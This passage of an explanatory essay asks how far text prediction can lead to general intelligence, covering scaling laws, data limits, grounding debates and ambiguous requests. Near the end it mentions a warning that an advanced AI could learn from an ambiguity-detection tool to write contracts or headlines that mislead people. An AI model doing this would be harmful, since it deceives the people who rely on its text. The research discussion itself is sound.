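When text records the outcome of an experiment or an election, the best prediction is the actual outcome, and a model gets a lower loss by predicting it better than any person could. This corrects a suggestion in *Building AGI Using Language Models* that a model asked what happens next would give roughly the average person's expectation, which may be true when the text records people's opinions.

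The list of primes also shows why rewarding superhuman prediction does not guarantee that a model will achieve it. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to factor their product on an ordinary computer. The loss would still reward a model for finding the factors, but the model would keep failing, as Yudkowsky himself points out. A model also has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, while the person who wrote the text may have spent an hour on the sentence. Commenters on his essay added that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach.

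They also challenged his statement that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". People, too, face tasks that nobody performs perfectly, such as predicting what they are about to see. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops this comparison using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations and correcting itself, and so builds a model of its surroundings. If the theory is right, learning by prediction has produced general intelligence at least once. But the brain predicts sights, sounds and the effects of its own movements, so the comparison is stronger evidence for learning by prediction than for learning from text.

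Chess provides direct evidence that a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on written records of games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for the period they used. The models learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

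The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, clearly above anyone in their training data, but only at a low "temperature", which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. This works as Condorcet's majority vote, with the players in the training data as the voters. Suppose that 40 percent of the players find the best move in some position, and the rest make many different mistakes, each made by at most 10 percent of players. A model that copies the players' frequencies also finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but at a temperature near zero it finds it almost every time.

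As with Condorcet's theorem, the effect depends on people making different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500, an ordinary rating for a club player, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. They proved that, under their assumptions, a model that merely copies the mixture of its experts can never beat the best of them. The models made fewer blunders than the players they learned from, but the experiment provides no evidence that they invented better strategies. Chess notation is published text, but it isn't natural language.

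*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cancelling of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In "skill selection", the model relies on whichever expert is good at each problem, so it can outperform every one of them across many subjects. In "skill generalization", it does something none of the experts could do, as it would by connecting the pump manual to the geological survey. The paper tested these ideas with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

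Skill selection alone could take a text-trained system a long way, because nobody has read more than a tiny part of what is online. The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones (2006) foresaw something like this in *Collective intelligence*. She described the Web as the noise of countless separate minds, which no single tidy scheme could organise, and thought statistics were the right way to approach it. She thought the challenge for AI would be to achieve a "mega-intelligence" free of any one person's limits. She expected that making its results comprehensible to individual people would also become harder.

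### How much a larger library would help

Real models learn from a finite amount of text. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and looked for a formula that would predict their loss. They proposed

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having finite text. The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each of them, or 1.4 trillion tokens in all.

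Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, became suspicious because the margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. They recovered the results of 240 runs by reading the positions and colours of points in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The corrected formula is

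L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Chinchilla, this gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. About 92 percent of the loss is the floor E, and more text could remove at most 0.075. The last term shrinks slowly as the amount of text grows:

| Training text | Loss from finite text, corrected fit | Same, original fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla, 2022) | 0.075 | 0.142 |
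| 15 trillion tokens (roughly Meta's Llama 3, 2024) | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 300 trillion tokens (an estimate of all usable public text) | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.021 per token, or about 1 percent. Over a 300-token answer, this adds up to 6.3, so the better model would typically give the actual text about 550 times as much probability (e^6.3). By a rule of thumb in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, that improvement is worth about as much as having someone pick the best of 550 drafts. The comparison is rough, and we can't tell from the loss whether the gain would come from better reasoning about pumps or better guesses at surnames.

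These figures are also less certain than their decimals suggest. All three amounts of text in the table are outside the range of the original experiments. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the whole gain from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, and the losses were read from the colours in a graph, which was accurate only to about 0.01. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting parameters, which supports the general pattern. But the formula may have the wrong form. In *Skaling* (2026), its error was more than twice that of a newer formula when extrapolating to larger amounts of data in one set of training runs.

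E is the floor for one model design trained in one way on one collection of text, so it may differ from the true entropy of text. A model with a better design, or one that can use text from further back in a document, might predict things that these models never could. So even if the formula suggests that more text will soon stop helping much, text may still contain more to learn.

### When public text runs out

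Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave the figure of 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated how much public, human-written text is good enough for training, then raised the total to reflect the extra value of training on some of it more than once, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Their 90 percent interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on more text than is efficient for their size.

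The shortage arises because the data used in training is growing faster than the data on the Internet. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, from April 2024, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla put the growth of training data at 200 percent a year and the growth of Internet data at about 7 percent. At those rates, a training set of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would overtake a stock of 300 trillion in slightly less than three years, or by early 2027.

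The biggest AI companies no longer publish how much text they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has reached the limit. Researchers have begun to treat that limit as real. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the true limiting factor, because the Web grows roughly linearly while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also describes data, not computing power, as the bottleneck.

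Some kinds of text run short long before the total supply does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists medical and mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English as examples. If only a dozen pages cover the wells in one district, it makes little difference to a question about pumps there whether the Web holds 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion.

### Repeating and rewriting text

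The simplest response is to train on the same text for several complete passes, called epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the total number of training tokens as D = U × N_E, where U is the number of unique tokens and N_E is the number of epochs. The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. The question is how soon repeated text becomes less useful than new text, as it eventually must.

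Research from 2023 found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Further repetition still brought worthwhile gains until about 16 epochs, and none after 40. If this held for the largest models, a developer with 50 trillion good tokens could train almost as if it had 200 trillion.

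*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the rule of four epochs applies only to medium-sized models, with about 3 billion parameters, trained on roughly the amount of text that the Chinchilla formula recommends. The best number of epochs falls as models and their training sets grow. This trend is extrapolated from a fitted formula, but if it holds, training repeatedly on the same text is a less promising way to build an AGI.

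The main problem is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In the 2023 formula, the value of repeated text could shrink towards zero but not become negative. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) points out that most of the overfitted runs had been removed before the formula was fitted. In the newer study, a model with 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and its loss fell and then rose. Making the model bigger helped little, as a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

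*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* extends the Chinchilla formula with a penalty for overfitting. Under the new formula, repeating the training text beyond a certain point does harm, and the developer should use the computing power for a larger model instead. Better training methods can avoid some of this harm and so get more out of the same text. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder, reduced overfitting by about 70 percent.

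Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text, for example by turning a rambling forum thread about pumps into clear questions and answers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites 2024 work that used rephrased web text as an alternative to repeating the same text. This plausibly helps because a model trained on several wordings of a fact is less able to memorise one sentence and may be more likely to recall the fact when asked about it in new words.

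The data-processing inequality limits this approach too. If the rewriting model learned only from public text, its output can't contain more information about the world than that text did. It may spell out conclusions that the originals only implied, which could help with combining facts from separate documents. Synthetic text can add something new only if it passes through an outside check, such as a program that tests whether a proof is valid. Without one, rewriting the pump manual won't reveal how long the seal lasts in sandy water, and if the rewriting model produces a wrong figure, the next model will learn it as though someone had measured it.

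## Whether words alone can teach what they refer to, from 2020

A system could learn from text that sand wears out rubber seals and still be unable to pick out a seal on a workbench. Such a system would lack grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to that doesn't depend only on other words. If solving problems requires understanding, and understanding requires grounding, then more text won't help, however well a model predicts it.

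This worry is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching one string of characters with another. People outside the room think someone inside understands Chinese, but Searle argued that nobody does. He thought the same was true of any computer running a program, even one inside a robot with cameras, so his argument is not a reason to distrust text in particular. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a reason that does apply to text. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary looks up an unknown word, finds only more unknown words, and can keep looking up words forever without learning what any of them mean. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and thought that some words must get their meaning through the senses.

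### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out what the speaker wants, which involves an actual window. A language model trains only on the expressions, which they call form, and they argue that form alone doesn't contain enough information for a model to learn that relation.

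They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

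Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be friendly and consistent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and couldn't build the catapult. But B often answered messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied because A assumes the sender means something by it.

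Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus has no idea what A means and would fail, because the task requires connecting words to real objects, as well as reasoning and creative thinking.

They tried the bear problem on GPT-2. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five answers gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave none. They argued that no "pure" language model, meaning one trained only to predict text, could do this sum.

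Bender and Koller were wrong about the sum. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, yet it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing some worked examples, according to a paper OpenAI published just over a month before Bender and Koller presented theirs.

The octopus also has much less to learn from than a model trained on the Web. A and B both know what a coconut is, so they have no reason to explain it to each other, but many web pages explain it. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that never learned meanings would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This answer overlooks the possibility, central to the argument from prediction, that a learner might find general rules and apply them to new cases. Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios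 "illustrative, not diagnostic". They explain what Bender and Koller believe, but nobody has carried out the test they describe.

Bender and Koller add two plainer examples to the story. In the first, a model trains on Java programs without seeing what they do when run, and then has to run one. In the second, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data lacks what the tasks require.

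Their argument applies only to base models, which are trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from reading comprehension tests with marked answers. It might also learn some from the tests that programmers publish alongside their code, if its developers had enabled it to interpret them. Their argument therefore has little bearing on the middle version of the claim, in which a model also practises on tasks that a computer can check.

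### A proof about assertions

Programmers' tests often contain assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value. After "x = 3", for example, a programmer may write "assert x == 3", and a learner that sees many such lines could work out what "=" does. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" also make assertions. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether assertions contain enough information to learn meaning from, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021).

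The imaginary learner gets more help than any real text could give. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the right answer. But it must meet a very strict standard. After a finite number of questions about each expression, it must represent the expressions so that anyone can tell from the representations alone which ones have the same value, in every possible context and without a single mistake.

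They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. Arithmetic is an example, because 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals 2 + 6. It stops at the first yes, which is "8". It also stops there for 3 + 5, so it gives both expressions the same representation.

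They also proved that it can be impossible if the value of an expression depends on its context. Their example is a family of simple programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000, and the answer was always yes. M might be infinite and the answer always yes, or M might be 1,001 and the answer no from 1,001 onward. Asking more questions leaves the same uncertainty about higher numbers, so no procedure can learn every language in this family.

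The result depends heavily on the strict standard. Merrill and colleagues note that if only numbers up to some maximum matter, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A person who could only try numbers and see the answers would also never know whether M was infinite, so the difficulty comes from finite evidence and is not specific to text. The researchers say they proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder to learn, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

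Experiments suggest that meaning is harder to learn when it depends on context. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained models of the same types as GPT-2 and Facebook's RoBERTa on formulas in an artificial logical language. When each expression always had the same value, the models could consistently work out and compare the values. When the researchers let the values vary with context and kept everything else the same, the models did substantially worse. Meaning in human languages also varies with context, as Bar-Hillel's "pen" shows.

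### Meaning from other words and other people

Researchers disagree about whether grounding is necessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mostly from a concept's role among other concepts. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even a postage stamp does not need a particular physical appearance. People would still call a piece of glass, or an electronic tag inside the envelope, a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters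 and delivery has therefore learned much of what the word means.

Text can reveal such relations because people's concepts influence what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that the path of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from measurements of only one. Text may similarly contain more information about what produced it than is obvious.

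They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others, and agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. In their view, its concept of a coconut is incomplete, much as people's concept of water was before anyone knew it was H₂O. This is a good reply to the claim that models have no meaning at all, but a partial concept may lack the part a practical problem requires.

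Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something without direct contact with it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives an example adapted from theirs, in which a woman called Lucy has heard people mention the mathematician Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she says "Peano", because she learned the name from people who used it for him. A language model also learns names from people's use of them, so Mandelkern and Linzen think it may be able to refer in the same way.

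Other philosophers reply that picking up a name takes more than repeating it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that Lucy's intentions help determine whom she refers to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Hilary Putnam, whose work inspired this view of reference, held that speakers must intend to use a word for the same kind of thing as everyone else does. Whether language models have such intentions is controversial.

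Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the result has little practical value. Lucy refers to Peano, but she is not a good source of information about him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even a program that only counts short sequences of words can produce meaningful text. If so, a system can produce meaningful text and still be unable to help someone fend off a bear.

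### Colour for people who have never seen it

People blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others say, so their knowledge of it is a natural test of how much words can teach. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about colour.

Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to have the same colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Both also applied this reasoning to invented objects. The researchers concluded that conversation conveys how colour works better than it conveys arbitrary facts about which thing has which colour.

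A model trained on the Web may have the opposite strengths, because its training text repeats the arbitrary facts far more often than anyone hears them. It can also learn something about how colours relate. Piantadosi and Hill cite one experiment in which a text-trained model recovered key parts of how colours are arranged by similarity, such as orange lying between red and yellow. In another, language models needed only a few examples to match their arrangement of concepts to the real one.

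The comparison with blind people is limited because they can touch, peel and eat a banana, and they have spent their lives among people who respond to what they say and do. Words can evidently make up for much of what one missing sense would have taught, but this doesn't show that they could make up for all the senses at once.

### Boards and maps inside models

Ellie Pavlick, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), proposes treating the dispute as an empirical question. If models with and without grounding have measurably different concepts, experiments can show which concepts are closer to people's. Researchers can also look inside a text-trained model for anything that corresponds to the outside world.

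Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained a small model to predict the next move in about 20 million simulated games. They gave it only lists of moves, such as "F5" and "D6", without the rules or any description of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01 percent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening from the training data, the model still made almost no illegal moves in such games, so it had not just memorised the lists.

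The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the board position from the model's internal activity. The probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent when it used the activity of an untrained model. They also changed the model's activity so that the probe would report a flipped disc in some square. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the model was using its record of the board to predict moves.

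But Othello is much simpler than the world. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, while public text leaves out most of what happens. The experiment refutes the claim that training on sequences of symbols can teach a model only which symbols tend to follow which, but it doesn't show how much text can teach about the real world.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether models trained on text represent where real places are. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of about 40,000 places worldwide and recorded the models' internal activity for each name. They used some of the places to fit a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from that activity, then tested it on the rest. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in location. It worked much less well for places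 within New York City.

This map may come from simple patterns in what people write. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that you can estimate the distance between two American cities by counting how often newspapers mention them close together in the text. Even if such patterns explain the map, the model still got the locations from words. The mapping experiment doesn't show whether the model uses them. The researchers supplied the coordinates for fitting the formula, and a formula can find information that plays little part in the model's answers.

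Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a model can give good directions without having learned a good map (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models' directions were nearly always valid, but the street map those directions implied contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others. When the researchers forced detours about 1 percent of the time, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

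This result is more worrying for practical problems. Ordinary directions resemble the training data, but a detour requires the model to know how the streets connect. A faulty pump that behaves unusually could expose the same kind of gap in a model that answers common questions about pumps perfectly. However, the taxi models were small and trained only on directions, while the whole Web would also include descriptions of the streets.

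### Comparing models' concepts with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,442 words and compared their ratings with people's. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, did not directly involve the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through sight, smell or another sense, or through moving a part of the body.

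The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and suggested that a system may need only some of people's sensory experience to form concepts like theirs.

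These findings fit the idea that text teaches some things much better than others. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome them as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. But models with and without image training often differ in size and in other parts of their training, so images may not explain all of the difference in their results. A model may also agree with people about how much "kick" involves the leg without being able to say how to kick down a door.

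The gap may also come partly from how models use what they have learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. This training used only words and numbers, with no camera or robot. It may have helped the model use sensory knowledge it already had, or just taught it how people use the rating scale.

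*The Grounding Gap* (May 2026) found that models also differ from people on abstract concepts, where one might expect text to be enough. The study gave 21 models two psychological experiments in which participants list whatever properties come to mind for an abstract word. People often mention feelings, social situations and bodily experiences. The mix of properties that models produced correlated with the human mix at 0.37 at most, while people's answers were consistent enough to allow a correlation above 0.9.

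The models came closer to people when the researchers asked them for ratings instead of lists. The researchers also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. The models seem to have some of this knowledge but mention it less readily than people do. That could make them less useful as advisers. A mechanic might suggest feeling a loose bearing for roughness, while a model might mention the roughness only when asked about touch. The 21 models included leading commercial ones, many of which also train on images, so training on text alone can't explain all of the gap.

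### A child's eyes and a library

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argues that text is too small a source of information. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second to the brain, so the child has received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

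through the eyes alone. A large training set of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, contains about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore received about twice as much data as the model, in four years, without reading anything.

These figures are very rough. In an earlier version of the comparison, LeCun assumed ten times as much data per second and concluded that a child had taken in 50 times as much data as the largest models were trained on. If Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens is right, public text amounts to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or ten times the child's total.

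A more basic objection is that raw bytes do not measure useful information. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours could record 10¹⁴ bytes without teaching anyone much. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the data repeats what came just before. Text is much denser, because somebody thought each sentence worth writing. LeCun accepts a version of this point. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors write that "Pixels are not state", meaning that an image is not a useful description of what is happening. They want AI systems to predict a compact summary of the world instead of every pixel.

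People blind from birth receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they grow up with general intelligence, which further weakens the comparison. Sight can't be essential to general intelligence, although touch, movement or contact with other people might be.

The number of words children hear is better evidence that they learn from something besides language. Andrew Ng, in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, estimates that a child hears about 10 million words a year, while GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion. A four-year-old has therefore heard about 40 million words, or one for every 12,500 in GPT-3's training data, yet can follow instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen. Evolution may account for some of the difference, and experience of the world probably accounts for much of the rest. Ng thinks that training on so much text can partly make up for the missing experience, even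 if the resulting picture of the world is impoverished.

Goldfeder and colleagues disagree that language is enough for intelligence. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The test is a good one for robots, but a text-only system could fail it for lack of eyes and hands and still be able to tell someone else how to make the coffee.

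### Lacking meaning and failing at the task

The octopus story supports the conclusions that the octopus doesn't know what its words mean and that it will fail to help A. These are easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. B understands every word about the bear and the sticks, and might still have no idea how to fight off a bear.

Bender and Koller allow that a system can succeed at a task without understanding meaning. They discuss programs that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their argument, but they suggest concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could give the same reply about any task that a text-trained model turned out to do well, including giving advice about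 bears. If so, their claim about meaning doesn't help predict which problems a model can solve, and someone who only wants a working pump doesn't need to settle it.

Their practical prediction needs separate evidence, such as the taxi detours or the weak results on ratings of movement. This evidence suggests that a text-trained system is most likely to fail when a problem departs from what people usually write about, or depends on how something feels or moves. How often it fails depends partly on how much physical skill people have put into words.

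It also depends on who does the grounding. In the strict version of the claim, the system only gives advice, and a person connects its words to real objects. If a villager can't tell which part is the foot valve, a text-only system that has never seen one could still tell them to look at the bottom of the intake pipe for a strainer with a flap inside that lets water through in only one direction. If the flap has broken off, the villager has to notice that and tell the system.

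## Ambiguous requests and clearer forms of knowledge, from 2021

Suppose the villager does notice a fault and types, "The seal has gone again." "Gone" is ambiguous because it can mean worn out or missing, and "the seal" is underspecified because the pump has three. A system may know every meaning of "gone" and the purpose of every seal, and still send the villager to replace the wrong one.

More reading would help only a little. If the piston seal is at fault in 70 percent of such complaints on repair forums, the system can guess that and be right 70 percent of the time. Public text can't remove the remaining uncertainty, which is about what one person meant. A reader with enough general knowledge can interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, but even an experienced mechanic would have to ask the villager which seal they meant.

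### Why no conversation stays clear forever

In *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, Howe and Yampolskiy (2021) argue that people can never rule out such misunderstandings. "Eliminate the target with a bomb" may be an order to use a bomb to eliminate the target, or to eliminate the target who is carrying a bomb. "No student solved exactly two problems" may mean that no student solved a total of two problems, or that there were exactly two problems no student solved.

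The main argument uses a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. After each utterance, a conversation is either clear or ambiguous. A clear conversation stays clear with probability β, and an ambiguous one stays ambiguous with probability α, both strictly between 0 and 1. The chance that a clear conversation stays clear for n more utterances is βⁿ. If β is 0.99, this is 37 percent for 100 utterances and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. The chance approaches zero as n grows, so a conversation that never ends is certain to become ambiguous eventually.

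The mathematics is correct, but the premise that every utterance carries some risk already contains most of the conclusion. The same model also gives the share of time that a long conversation spends in the ambiguous state:

(1 − β) / [(1 − α) + (1 − β)].

The share is about 1.2 percent if people clear up 80 percent of ambiguities with their next utterance (α = 0.2), and about 17 percent if they clear up only 5 percent. People who check what was meant can get close to perfect communication, though perfection may be impossible.

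Howe and Yampolskiy also warn that the most probable reading may be the wrong one. If two business partners had accepted each other's contracts for years, a program trained on their correspondence would also accept the one contract that a partner wanted to refuse.

Howe and Yampolskiy suggest that a system that detects an ambiguity could leave the decision to a person. They also suggest that organisations could write their rules in a controlled language, a restricted form of English in which each sentence is meant to have only one reading. Their third suggestion is based on prefix codes, in which no code word is the beginning of another. If A is 0, B is 10 and C is 11, the string 01011 can only be A, B, C. Such a code would prevent confusions like "youth in Asia" and "euthanasia", where the listener doesn't know where one word ends and the next begins. It would not help with "the seal", where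 the listener knows which words the villager used but not which meaning was intended.

They add that a tool for detecting ambiguity could be misused. An advanced AI could train on the tool's output and learn to write contracts or headlines that mislead people.

### Language as a way to share information

The philosopher LaCroix (2024) has more confidence in language. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, he argues that robust value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want even in complex situations, requires linguistic communication, though communication alone does not guarantee it.

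LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. He thinks missing information contributes more to the problem than differing goals do. In a standard economic model, an employer who knew everything a worker knew could write a contract that made the worker do exactly what the employer wanted. And two parties with the same goal can still fail. Suppose one person picks a number, and both win a prize if the other guesses it. The guesser will probably get it wrong unless the first person can communicate the number. Language can convey such information in as much detail as anyone needs, because people can combine words into new phrases without limit.

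The guessing game models the villager's request well, because both sides want the pump to work and only one knows which seal has failed. The contract models AI less well, because a contract controls only a party that someone can reward or punish. LaCroix concedes that the economic model is an idealisation.

He objects to having a system learn what people want by watching them instead of asking, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A villager who walks past the pump to a distant well may dislike the taste of the pump's water or think the pump is broken. Asking is also faster than watching, which matters in an emergency.

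LaCroix rejects behaviour as a guide because it is too ambiguous, while Howe and Yampolskiy hold that language is always ambiguous too. Together, these claims would make robust alignment impossible if it required perfectly clear communication, but LaCroix's argument only requires people to be able to convey the information that matters. They can do that by correcting misunderstandings as they arise. For example, a listener can ask what a sentence meant and get a more specific one in reply.

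They also worry about different systems. Howe and Yampolskiy fear, among other things, an AI skilled enough to exploit ambiguity. LaCroix doubts that today's language models communicate at all, partly because of Bender and Koller's argument that systems do not learn meaning from form. He concedes that an ability that only functions like understanding might prevent some failures. For ambiguous requests, that ability would have to include noticing that a sentence has a second reading.

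### How well models notice a second reading

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this ability. Linguists annotated 1,645 examples, and the researchers identified ambiguity by its effect on what a sentence implies. "The seal has gone", for example, implies that the pump is missing a part on only one reading. When GPT-4 wrote out the possible meanings, human judges accepted 32 percent of its attempts, compared with 90 percent of the versions in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

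Later tests used deliberate variations to catch models that had memorised famous examples. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, expanded 40 ambiguous sentences into a set of 1,529. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either of them could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but with "book" only one reading makes sense. The researchers tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters each, from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma families. On sentences with this kind of grammatical ambiguity, the models' average accuracy was between 36 and 53 percent, no better than guessing, and Gemma scored highest by answering "yes" to nearly everything.

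The models' internal activity contained more information than their answers. For 142 variants of the telescope sentence, a probe could tell the ambiguous ones from the others with about 90 percent accuracy. But the probe may have detected only whether the last noun was something people look through, because the right answer in those variants depended mostly on that.

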